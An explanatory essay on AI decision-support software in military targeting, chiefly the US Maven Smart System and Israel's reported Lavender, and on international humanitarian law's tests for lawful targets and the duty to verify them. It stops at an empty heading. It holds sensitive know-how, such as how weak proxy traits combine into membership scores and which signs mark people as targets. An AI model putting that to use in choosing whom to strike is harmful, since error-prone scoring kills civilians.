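# Legitimate military targets and human choice among AI-generated options

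## How a strike is decided and where AI enters

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and how, then check the results. Intelligence analysts study images and intercepted communications, targeting officers turn the findings into proposals, military lawyers advise on the proposals, and a commander approves or refuses them. Computers have helped with parts of this process for decades. Newer machine-learning software can search far more imagery than any staff could, mark possible targets in it and, in some cases, suggest how to strike them.

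An AI decision-support system flags, scores or ranks possible targets or strike options for a person, who makes the decision. Earlier systems followed fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always produces the same answer from the same inputs. A machine-learning system has no such formula to inspect. According to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), it might label an object a missile because the object closely matches things labelled as missiles in its training data. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the word "support" with some reluctance because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, and they see cases where the software appears to weaken that role.

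### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the main targeting software of the US armed forces, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and first used to label objects in drone footage. The project was needed because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, says analysts then spent about 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and that the data-analytics company Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards.

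Maven, which now usually means the Maven Smart System, combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents in a single map-based display. All US combatant commands use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and NATO allies use it too. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which secures its long-term funding. Palantir's contract has a ceiling of $1.3 billion, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*.

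### From detection to damage assessment

Suppose a satellite photograph of an industrial estate shows a long truck beside a warehouse. The truck may be a missile launcher or a mobile crane.

A computer-vision model processes the image first. In Maven, the model finds and labels possible targets, and the first person to look at the image sees each one inside a yellow box. Defense One reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September 2026 that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite imagery and now get it in minutes with the detections already marked.

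That person is an analyst, whose job is to confirm or reject the label. The analyst looks for other evidence, such as earlier pictures of the same spot, a radar return, or the kind of radio signal that launcher crews send. Before Maven, this could mean walking between terminals and collecting printouts. The analyst also has to check whether people are working in the warehouse ten metres away, which is a separate question from whether the truck is a launcher.

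If the evidence holds up, a targeting officer enters the truck into a target workflow, a digital file that passes from desk to desk. The file records the truck's location and why destroying it would serve the commander's aims. The staff check it against the no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm the attack will cause. They also work out a course of action, which pairs the target with a weapon and a time. For this step, CSIS describes a recommendation algorithm in Maven that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out the strike, and a display on which the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

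A military lawyer then reads the file and advises whether the attack would be lawful, usually relying on what the analyst and the targeting officer have put in it. The commander, or an officer with the commander's delegated authority, decides whether to approve the strike, refuse it or send the file back with questions. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, the user orders the strike from the same screen that showed the detection.

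After the strike, analysts compare new images with the old ones to see whether the weapon hit the truck, whether the truck still works and whether anybody else was hurt. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven can process these damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, so one targeting cycle leads directly into the next.

The time this takes depends on the kind of strike. US doctrine separates deliberate targeting, for targets the staff know in advance, from dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up during operations or that the staff find too late to plan for. A deliberate file can be months or years old before anyone acts on it. Lawyers and commanders have time to read it, and the main danger is that the facts have changed since the analyst wrote it. For example, a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, and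 a preliminary US assessment found that intelligence maps still did not show the building's conversion to civilian use. The truck is a dynamic target. It may drive off in twenty minutes, so the analyst, the targeting officer, the lawyer and the commander (often in one room or on one call) do the same jobs in a fraction of the time.

Decision-support systems are spreading into this hurried work, and the ICRC notes a trend towards using them further down the chain of command. It cites estimates by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, whose study it commissioned, that the time needed for a search and analysis could fall from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. It also points out that US Army guidance on preventing civilian casualties recommends "tactical patience", or slowing down.

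### How much, and how fast

Figures about Maven come from different places and count different things. CSIS reports that the system, as set up by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources in 2024. It takes that number from Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on Project Maven. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

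CSIS also reports, as its own claim, that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and calls this ten times what was possible before. "Helped" could mean many things, and the figure does not show how many of those targets started as machine detections and how many were already on file. An air campaign usually opens with targets that staffs prepared beforehand, so a strike every minute and a half on that first day need not mean that people made decisions at that rate.

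CSIS quotes an assessment, without naming its author, of the 18th Airborne Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. It found that a cell of roughly 20 people in the Army corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was supported by more than 2,000 staff. The assessment compares a war with an exercise, in which a wrong label kills nobody, and the comparison gives no error rate for either cell.

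Officials have since given larger totals. Harper reports that Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The White House said all of them were legitimate military targets, but Klare notes that *The New York Times* and other media reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, claims that 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks to plan, and that one person can now plan them in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). That is about 14 seconds of the planner's time per strike. Sankar has a commercial interest in the claim, and his figures leave out the hours that analysts, lawyers and commanders spend. If planning time shrinks that much and review time does not, review becomes the slow step, and the lawyer and the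 commander come under pressure to hurry.

### Which language models Maven uses

Computer vision finds objects in pictures. Since late 2024 Maven has also contained large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The first was Anthropic's Claude. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. In *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC article republished by MyJoyOnline, sources said that officials also used the technology when compiling one-page briefs to send up the chain of command. The briefs may matter as much as the target lists, because a commander who reads the brief without opening the imagery is deciding from a summary that a language model helped to write.

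Maven no longer uses Claude. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Accounts differ on when the change happened. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that its users had adopted newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The BBC's sources said that Claude was still in use in Maven the week before the Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped using it. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* also reports the department's confirmation that it had ended all use of Anthropic products. Sankar gives a longer list of replacements, including Google's models and open-weight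 ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, but he was speaking of the whole department rather than Maven specifically.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks a target without further human approval, so its operator may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Some of these weapons contain no AI. Governments have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 a review conference in Geneva agreed to continue work for another two years, rather than start the negotiations on binding rules that the UN and many states wanted. Nadibaidze and colleagues think this long focus on weapons has drawn attention away from software that may matter more. Because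 a person is supposed to approve each strike, Maven is not an autonomous weapon, and neither are Israel's Lavender and Habsora, which propose people and buildings as targets.

The line is clear in theory but can blur in practice. The ICRC, drawing on Holland Michel's study, explains that this can happen when a complex system merges several analyses into one output. People once took part in each step, but their only remaining role may be to approve or reject a finished plan.

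In the truck example, an analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer each do their part, so somebody has at least three chances to notice that the supposed launcher is a crane. Those separate chances are lost if software merges detection, nomination, choice of weapon and damage estimate. The commander then receives a single proposal to strike a launcher at a given location with a given aircraft, with low expected harm. The commander can still say no, but without other evidence can only decide whether to rely on the system. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality".

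Palantir rejects this picture, saying that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Sankar says that AI picking the targets is "not what's happening". The public demonstrations fit this account of the sequence, since a person selects the detection and a person orders the strike. Even when review is thin, whoever approves a strike in Maven sees a particular truck in a particular place on the screen, and an investigator can later ask why that truck was approved. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, may strike a truck that no person ever had in mind. But the demonstrations don't show how much checking people do at each step.

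### What the law asks of the people involved

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places three main duties on those who plan and decide attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to take every practicable step to verify the target and reduce civilian harm.

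These duties fall on people. The ICRC's view is that commanders may use software to inform a legal judgement, but a technical indicator cannot replace that judgement. The duty to consider all available information may even be a reason to use software, in its view. It adds that one system's output alone is unlikely to be enough to determine whether an object is a lawful target.

When an AI tool draws a yellow box labeled "launcher" on an image, that part of the image resembles the launchers in the tool's training set. The label doesn't establish whether a launcher is there now, or whether the law permits attacking it if it stands beside a warehouse. The commander who clicks to approve the strike may have considered both questions, or may only have thought that the system is usually right. Understanding any such strike therefore requires finding out both what the tool established and what the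 commander decided.

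## What the law counts as a military target

States agreed in 1977 on a definition of the objects that armed forces may attack, though no treaty lists every lawful target. The people they may attack fall into several categories, and states still disagree about where some of these end. Few would dispute that the truck beside the warehouse meets the definition if it is a missile launcher, but if it is a crane, the answer depends on who is using it, what for, and whether they have stopped.

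The definition is in Article 52(2) of *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, the treaty with the main modern rules on whom and what armed forces may attack. The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, but they accept parts of it as customary law, which binds states through their general practice. Dinstein writes in *Legitimate Military Objectives Under The Current Jus In Bello* that the United States accepts this definition with one change of wording, which matters a good deal for oil. The United States has also joined two protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that contain the definition word for word.

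### The definition, clause by clause

Under Article 52(2), objects are military targets only if they "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action". Destroying, capturing or neutralising the object must also offer "a definite military advantage" in "the circumstances ruling at the time". An object that fails either test is a civilian object, and attacking it is unlawful. The rule applies to attacks of any size, from an air raid to a single sniper shot.

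Nature, location, purpose and use are alternatives, so an object needs to meet only one of them. An object's nature is its built-in character. Dinstein lists sixteen kinds of object that he thinks qualify by nature, including military vehicles, missile launching sites, barracks, arms factories, weapons laboratories and defence ministries. Location covers places that matter because of where they are, such as a mountain pass an army has to cross. Use means what the enemy is doing with the object now, and purpose means what the enemy intends to do with it later. If an army has requisitioned a hotel as its headquarters from Monday, the hotel can already be a military objective on the Saturday before. A satellite photograph taken that Saturday would not reveal the plan, so the attacker would have to learn of it from another source.

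The object has to contribute to military action, though not to any particular battle. A depot far behind the front qualifies.

The advantage has to be military, and it has to be concrete rather than merely hoped for. Dinstein rejects the scholar Burrus Carnahan's argument that a change in the enemy's negotiating position is a legitimate military advantage. He accepts the dominant view that an attacker may count the benefit of an attack as a whole. For example, a raid that achieves nothing where the bombs fall may still draw the enemy's attention to the wrong part of the front. But an attack is a limited event, so the attacker can't treat the whole war as one attack. Dinstein also concedes that the two sides will seldom agree on the value of a long-term advantage.

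The words about circumstances mean that both tests depend on the situation at a particular time. Dinstein gives the example of a church, which is a civilian object until snipers start using its steeple. It becomes a civilian object again once they have left and nobody plans to send them back. This can all happen in one morning, so a target file that was correct may be wrong a few hours later.

An object can meet one of the definition's two tests and fail the other, though some writers doubt that both tests are needed. Marco Sassòli and Antoine Bouvier, whom Dinstein quotes, find it hard to imagine an object that helps the enemy's military action but whose destruction offers no advantage, or the reverse. As an example of the reverse, suppose an air force bombs a shopping street so that fleeing families will clog the roads and hold up enemy reinforcements. The attacker gains a military advantage,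 but the attack is unlawful because the shops contributed nothing to the enemy's military action. For the first kind of case, suppose enemy convoys cross one of six neighbouring bridges and can switch to another within minutes. The bridge contributes to military action, but destroying it alone gains the attacker almost nothing. If the attacker planned to destroy all six, it could count the advantage of the whole attack.

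Dinstein says the definition is too abstract to help the people who must verify targets, and he would add a list of examples. A list would settle the status of most tanks and barracks, but it would help less with objects that are usually civilian, which are the harder cases.

### Five objects

A tank is a military objective by nature, whether it is moving, parked or in a repair shop. Dinstein writes that such objects qualify automatically in wartime, which is almost always right for a working tank. But attacking a burnt-out hull offers no military advantage, even though it still has a tank's outline.

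Dinstein counts the bridges of railways and trunk roads as military objectives by nature, while a village footbridge would qualify only if troops were using it, planned to use it, or needed the spot where it stands. On his view, the attacker need not show that any convoy has crossed the trunk-road bridge. The treaty's wording is stricter, because the advantage test applies to every object on the day of the attack. Destroying a trunk-road bridge may offer no military advantage if the front it supplied collapsed the week before.

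A power station may supply both an army's radar and a city's incubators. People often call such objects "dual-use", but Article 52(2) has no category between military objectives and civilian objects. On the usual reading, a station that contributes effectively to military action is a military objective even if most of its electricity goes to homes. The attacker must then weigh the harm to civilians under the rule of proportionality. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) gives the example of the Lang Chi hydroelectric plant in North Vietnam, which could supply 75 percent of the electricity for Hanoi's industrial and defence needs. In June 1972 US aircraft put twelve laser-guided bombs through the roof of the generator building, which measured 50 by 100 feet, and left the dam intact. The generators' military value justified destroying them, but breaching the dam would have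 required a separate judgement about proportionality.

On television stations, the manual cites a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal. The committee called the status of the media debatable. It thought a station inciting crimes, as in Rwanda, was a legitimate target, but one merely broadcasting propaganda to build support for the war was not. The view on propaganda follows from Article 52(2), because public support for a war is not military action. The view on incitement is harder to fit to the text, because the definition depends on what an object contributes militarily, not on whether its owners are committing a crime. Military use is a clearer ground for attack. If the army also sends its orders through the station's transmitter, the transmitter contributes to military action, even though that use isn't visible from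 outside.

The last case is a school that soldiers once used as a barracks. While they lived there, the school was a military objective by use. When they moved out for good, it stopped being one, because past use is not among the four grounds in the treaty. Dinstein thinks purpose-built barracks remain a military objective even when deserted, though he notes that another scholar has questioned this. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't apply to a building that is a school by nature, or to former military premises that have since become a school, as at Minab. The attacker has to find out whether the building is a school today, and an old file may record only the barracks.

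### Oil, cotton and "war-sustaining" objects

The US Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* replaces the phrase "military action" with "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". As Dinstein reports, the handbook allows attacks on economic targets that support the enemy's capability "indirectly but effectively". Its example comes from the American Civil War, when Union forces destroyed raw cotton in Confederate territory. Cotton sales paid for almost all Confederate arms and ammunition.

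There is a reasonable case for this position. A belligerent that imports its weapons depends on money much as one that makes its own depends on arms factories, and burning stockpiled exports may kill fewer people than fighting the army those exports would pay for.

Dinstein accepts "war-fighting", which he takes to mean the same as military action, but objects to "war-sustaining" because the link between exports and combat is too remote. Some countries depend almost entirely on coffee or banana exports, and if an attacker may burn those crops because they earn foreign currency, almost any civilian activity could become a target, especially in a long war. The experts who drafted the San Remo Manual, a 1995 restatement of the law of naval warfare, rejected a proposal to include the phrase. Dinstein's position fits Article 52(2) better than the US wording does, because "military action" is narrower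 than "war effort" and the US wording removes most of that difference.

Oil complicates the dispute because it is both a fuel and a source of income. The Department of Defense notes that oil refineries, storage and pipelines "have also been regarded as military objectives", and it cites the 1943 raids on the Ploesti oil fields in Romania. It also cites NATO's initial assessment that its 1999 campaign had destroyed or significantly damaged all of Yugoslavia's oil refineries and 57 percent of its petroleum reserves. These precedents mainly support attacks on fuel. German tanks and aircraft ran on petroleum, and Dinstein's list includes stocks of petroleum for military use. The Ploesti raids are therefore a weak precedent for attacking crude oil that a group sells abroad for cash, which is closer to the Confederate cotton.

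If an armed group controls an oil field, nearly everyone would call tanker trucks carrying fuel from it to the group's fighters military objectives. If the trucks carry crude to a foreign buyer, they are lawful targets on the US view but civilian objects on Dinstein's. The trucks may be identical in both cases, so the attacker needs to know where they are going and, on the US view, what the group does with the money.

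The United States applies the war-sustaining idea to objects, such as Confederate cotton, but not to people, such as the cotton's growers. Under its manual, buying war bonds, paying taxes or working in a munitions factory far from the fighting does not make a civilian a target.

### Soldiers, and civilians who join the fighting

Members of a state's armed forces are lawful targets because of their status. The enemy may attack them while they are fighting, standing in a mess line or asleep. The Department of Defense argues that a commander can move any member to a combat role at any time, so an army cook is as lawful a target as an infantryman. The ICRC agrees about regular forces. Medical and religious personnel are exceptions, and so is anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Soldiers stop being lawful targets when they leave active duty and return to civilian life.

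Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". No treaty defines "direct" or specifies how long "such time" lasts. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on both points after several years of meetings with legal experts. The guidance is not binding, and the United States has declined to accept significant parts of it as customary law. The ICRC considers an act direct participation only if it meets three criteria together.

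The test of harm has a fairly low threshold. The act must be likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity or, if it has no military effect, to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected things. Non-violent acts can meet the test, such as clearing the enemy's mines or tapping its high command's telephones. Refusing to work as an informer would not meet it, whatever the reason, and neither would cutting off a town's electricity, unless this affected military operations.

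Most civilians keep their immunity because of the requirement of direct causation, which the ICRC takes to mean that the harm must follow in a single causal step. An army can't fight without food and ammunition, but the people who produce them only build up its capacity to do harm. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part in hostilities even if the ambush would have worked without him. Because modern operations divide the work among many people, the ICRC also counts any act that is an integral part of a specific, coordinated attack. In a drone strike, this includes the acts of the person marking the target, the aircrew collecting data, the radio operator and whoever fires the missile. Distance is a poor guide, because a drone operator can take a direct part from hundreds of miles away, while a civilian cooking for troops beside the trench does not.

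The third test, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be designed to help one party to the conflict by harming another. Refugees who block a road that an army urgently needs aren't taking part in hostilities, but civilians who block it to help insurgents escape are. The two crowds could look alike from the air. The test depends on the act's objective purpose, and usually not on the person's private feelings about it. Someone who shoots at marauding soldiers to stop a rape or a robbery keeps civilian protection, as does a driver who doesn't know that the van contains a remote-controlled bomb.

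The Department of Defense's manual sets out a range of considerations instead of a fixed set of tests. These include how near the act is to the fighting, how much it contributes to the war effort, and whether soldiers traditionally do that kind of work. People who shoot, lay mines or direct artillery are treated the same under the manual as under the ICRC's guidance, but the two differ on acts further from the front. Under the ICRC's guidance, assembling and storing a bomb in a workshop normally comes too early in the chain of events to count as direct participation, although the ICRC's experts were divided on this. Under the manual, assembling such a bomb counts if done close to the time or place of the bomb's use.

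Weapons scientists are another hard case. W. Hays Parks, a senior US Army lawyer, argued in 1989 that the more than 900 civilians in the Manhattan Project could lawfully have been attacked because the atomic bomb mattered so much to the American war effort. The ICRC's experts generally thought that weapons scientists keep their protection from attack, though some doubted whether this could hold in such an extreme case.

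### Members of armed groups

A state's army has uniforms, ranks and a domestic law that settles who belongs to it. Insurgent groups mostly lack these. An article on the legal website Just Security explains that their members often live among civilians, and that states have to identify them by other signs, such as the jobs they do for the group.

The ICRC's solution is the continuous combat function. People have this function if their lasting role in the group is to prepare, carry out or command acts that amount to direct participation in hostilities. They are then no longer civilians, and the enemy may attack them at any time until they give up the role. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight can qualify before committing any hostile act. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists remain civilians however long they serve, unless they also participate directly in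 hostilities. The same goes for people who buy, smuggle or maintain weapons outside specific operations.

The ICRC sets this limit partly because a non-state party to a war often has political and humanitarian wings as well as fighters. It also worries that attackers will rely on family ties or loose affiliation, criteria that are prone to error and abuse.

Under the US approach, membership in an armed group is enough to make a person a target. Membership can be formal, as shown by evidence such as an oath, a rank or a name on a list. It can also be functional, which covers people who follow the group's orders, fight for it often enough, or do work like that of a state army's combat, combat support or combat service support troops. Because most groups hide their membership, the manual also allows for circumstantial signs, such as using a group's safe houses or clandestine routes, or travelling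 with its members in remote areas.

Much of the manual's support for these circumstantial signs comes from US court rulings on detainees. In *Uthman v. Obama* (2011), for example, the court gave weight to the route a man had taken and the people he was with when he was captured near Tora Bora. The judges were reviewing evidence about someone already in custody, and a later hearing could have corrected a mistake. A mistaken missile strike can't be corrected that way, so the same signs call for more caution when the decision is whether to kill.

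Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, argues that the ICRC gives too much weight to humanitarian concerns and too little to military necessity. The manual also quotes the Canadian military lawyer Kenneth Watkin, who argues on grounds of equality that people who do the same job as soldiers should be open to attack on the same terms. Otherwise, an insurgent group's quartermaster has more protection from attack than a conscript who works in the opposing army's kitchen. The ICRC could reply that the conscript wears a uniform. An attacker who misjudges what someone does for a clandestine group is likely to kill a civilian, and a broader definition of membership makes that mistake easier to make.

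Israel's Supreme Court reasoned differently in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It classed members of independent Palestinian armed groups as civilians under the law of international armed conflict, but it read the words "for such time" broadly. Under the court's reading, someone who has made a terrorist organisation his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts loses immunity for the whole chain, because the rest between attacks is only preparation for the next one. The court also read "direct" broadly enough to include people who plan an attack or send others to carry it out. For a regular fighter, the result is close to the US one. The court held that the state must not harm someone who has fought once and then stayed away, and that cases between these two must be examined individually.

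German prosecutors also took a position close to that of the US. When they reviewed a 2009 air strike at Kunduz in Afghanistan, they treated Taliban fighters as lawful targets because of their functional integration into the group, whatever they were doing at the time. On this view, a fighter becomes a civilian again only after clearly and irrevocably giving up that role.

### Four people

The ICRC and the United States agree that a civilian who drives a truck full of ammunition to a firing position at the front is taking a direct part in hostilities. In 2007 a US military commission found that Salim Hamdan had directly participated by driving two surface-to-air missiles near ongoing combat in Afghanistan, and Israel's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to transporting ammunition to the place where it will be used. If the civilian is driving the ammunition from the factory to a port,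 the ICRC considers the truck a military objective but the driver a protected civilian. The attacker may target the truck but must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm. The treaties do not say at what point between the factory and the front a driver begins to take a direct part in hostilities.

The second person is an armed group's accountant, who pays the fighters and has never carried a gun. The ICRC counts the accountant as a civilian, since finance does no direct harm. The US manual doesn't mention accountants, but paying soldiers is the kind of support work that a state's army gives to its own personnel, so an attacker could treat the accountant as a functional member. That would depend on whether the accountant worked for the group's fighting force or for a political party or charity connected with it, which a list of bank transfers might not show.

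Lawyers disagree most about the part-time fighter, such as a man who farms during the week, joins an occasional ambush, and is now asleep at home. In the ICRC's view, his participation in hostilities began when he prepared for the ambush and set out, and ended when he got back. If he fights only now and then, he is again protected from attack, although the authorities may still arrest and prosecute him. If fighting is his continuous function, he may be attacked even while asleep. The ICRC argues that attackers can't reliably tell whether a person who is doing nothing hostile has fought persistently in the past and means to fight again, so they would kill civilians by mistake under a rule based on that judgement.

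US lawyers call this a "revolving door" because a fighter could move in and out of protection at will. The Department of Defense rejects it because it would leave a farmer who fights at night better protected than a regular soldier, who is a target even while asleep. Under the manual, a person who repeatedly takes part in hostilities remains a target between attacks, unlike someone who took part once and has stopped for good. Members who leave a group have to make the break clear to the opposing forces, which could be difficult for someone who fears the group's revenge and wants to leave quietly.

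A single observation of the sleeping man doesn't provide enough information to apply either position. The ICRC's position depends on his role in the group, while the United States' position depends on his past conduct and whether he has given it up.

The fourth person is a wounded soldier, and there is little disagreement about the law in this case. Soldiers incapacitated by wounds are *hors de combat*, and nobody may attack them so long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. This protects a soldier lying unconscious, even beside a rifle. A wound alone doesn't give protection, so a soldier with a bandaged arm who is still firing remains a target. Soldiers who surrender are also protected, as are people parachuting from an aircraft in distress. A soldier can go from target to protected person in a second or two, so even a correct identification of an enemy soldier may no longer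 justify the shot.

### Hospitals, and lawful targets that an attacker must leave alone

Hospitals and medical staff have special protection on top of the ordinary protection of civilians. It also covers the army's own medical service, so an army doctor in uniform is not a lawful target. Under Article 12 of Additional Protocol I, a medical unit keeps its protection even if nobody has told the enemy where it is. A clinic therefore does not lose its protection by being left off a no-strike list. The same article bans the use of medical units to shield military objectives.

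This protection is harder to lose than that of an ordinary building. Under Article 13, a civilian medical unit can lose it only if someone uses the unit for acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian function. Having wounded fighters as patients does not count as such an act. The attacker must also first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may act only if the warning is ignored.

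An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. The ICRC explains in its casebook that the weapons and tactics must also be lawful, and that the attack must satisfy the rule of proportionality. A tank parked in a crowded market remains a military objective, but bombing it there may be unlawful, and the only lawful choice may be to wait until it drives away.

The July 2023 edition of the US manual, which the *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) reproduces in part, states that military necessity cannot justify what the law of war prohibits. German officials argued the opposite from the late nineteenth century to the Second World War, and the war crimes tribunals after that war rejected their argument. The same edition introduced a presumption of civilian status where there is doubt, according to the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual*.

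### What an attacker has to know

The duty to verify a target is part of the rule of precaution in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object targeted. Sari writes about autonomous weapons, but the division is just as useful when a person approves each strike.

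Targeting the truck beside the warehouse involves three separate findings. Legal qualification is the finding that enemy missile launchers are lawful targets, and it can cover a whole class of objects. Classification is the finding that this truck is a launcher. Identification is the finding that the truck now at these coordinates is the one the analyst classified. In Sari's view, the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object, so a commander who has approved "launchers" as a class has not yet verified any truck.

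Taken together, the tests for objects and people require an attacker to find out the following:

- Function: what the object does for the enemy's military action. For a power station, this means whether its electricity reaches the army, and how much the army relies on it.
- Future intention: what the enemy plans to do with an object that has no military use yet, or whether a fighter who has gone home intends to return.
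- Conduct: what a civilian is doing, what harm it is likely to cause and how directly, and whether it is meant to help one side against the other.
- Role: whether a person belongs to an army or armed group, and what the person does there. The ICRC looks for a lasting combat role, while the United States also accepts support work.
- Expected advantage: what the attacker would gain militarily from this attack, given the enemy's alternatives, such as the other five bridges.
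- Time: whether all of this is still true when the weapon strikes. The snipers may have left the steeple, the soldier may have surrendered, or the barracks may have become a school.

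## What a targeting tool computes

Targeting software uses data such as camera images and radio signals to infer facts that sensors can't record directly, such as what a man does for an armed group or what an attacker would gain by destroying a bridge. It relies on signs that tend to accompany those facts, and somebody has to decide how much the signs prove.

### The stages of verification

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, splits target verification into stages and argues that attackers must take feasible precautions at every one. The first stage is the legal qualification of a whole class, such as an armed group's fighters. Someone then picks a method for sorting individuals into or out of that class, and the features to sort by, such as a uniform. Soldiers could do the sorting face to face, analysts could do it from files, or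 software could make proposals for an analyst to review. The classification itself takes place only after these choices. If nobody knows where the classified person is, the attacker still has to find a location and establish that the person there is the right one.

A mistake at one stage can undo careful work at the others. NATO bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because it mistook the embassy for another building. More legal research on the intended target would not have prevented that error in identification.

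Wolf notes that soldiers have usually needed either classification or identification, not both. A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform doesn't need to know his name, and a team hunting a named commander doesn't need to classify him. Using software that picks names out of a population's records requires both steps, and each has its own errors.

According to reports from Gaza, software helped to classify people and then to locate them. It also helped choose the features used to classify them, because a machine-learning system learns from its training data which traits distinguish known members. Wolf saw no sign that Lavender played any substantial role in legal qualification. People had decided that operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were lawful targets, presumably in the same way they would have without software.

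### From weak traits to a single score

A legally determinative feature is the fact that makes someone a lawful target. Suppose lawyers have found that people carrying munitions for an armed group are open to attack. If software could detect that a person was carrying munitions for that group, it would sort people by the same fact that the lawyers relied on. (It would still have to tell a delivery at the front from one at a distant port.)

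A proxy feature only correlates with a fact that makes someone a target. Even a uniform is a proxy, since a soldier is a target because he belongs to the enemy's army, whether or not he is in uniform. Between two regular armies that enforce their dress rules, the correlation is so strong that Wolf thinks an attacker can practically ignore the remaining doubt. Armed groups that live among civilians have no marker as reliable. Wolf cites media reports that Israel used signs such as changing phones every few months, moving house often, or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. None of these signs makes anyone a target, and each is weak evidence alone.

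Several weak pieces of evidence can together make it likely that someone belongs to a group. Suppose one man in a hundred in a town is a member, and each of ten traits is twice as common among members as among other men. The odds that a man picked at random is a member are 1 to 99, and each trait he shows doubles them. One trait gives odds of 2 to 99, or about 2 percent. Five give 32 to 99, or 24 percent, and all ten give 1,024 to 99, or 91 percent. Wolf's own illustration gives similar figures. Someone who shows all ten traits might be a target with 90 percent probability, and someone who shows nine with 80 or 75 percent, depending on which is missing. A trait can also lower the probability. In Wolf's example, being female cuts it from 90 percent to 0.1 percent.

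Doubling the odds for each trait is valid only if the traits are independent. A family that flees its home changes address, buys a new SIM card and borrows a cousin's handset. These three traits have one cause, so counting them separately multiplies the odds by eight when multiplying by two might be right. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) makes a similar point about Gaza, where new phones and repeated moves may only reflect displacement. A trained model can allow for the overlap if its training data contain enough displaced families, but data gathered before a war will contain few. It is unclear how far this affected Lavender because Human Rights Watch has cautioned that its exact inputs are not fully accessible to outsiders.

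The training data also reflect earlier human judgements. Emelie Andersin's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, published by the Lieber Institute, explains that Lavender reportedly used supervised learning, in which people label examples and the software looks for similar patterns elsewhere. Whoever labelled the examples had to decide who counted as a member of an armed group. If they included the group's accountants and recruiters, the software will look for more people like them. The ICRC would call most of those people civilians, while the United States might not. The software cannot settle that disagreement, and its output doesn't show which definition the labellers used.

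Officers who used Lavender said that the working definition of a Hamas operative was sometimes broad enough to include police officers and civil defence staff, so these people could get high scores even when the software worked correctly. Wolf describes another problem with labelled training data. If nearly all the targets in the data belong to one ethnic group and nearly all the civilians to another, the software may treat ethnicity as a sign of being a target. It would then flag too many civilians where everyone belongs to the first group.

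### Lavender, according to six officers

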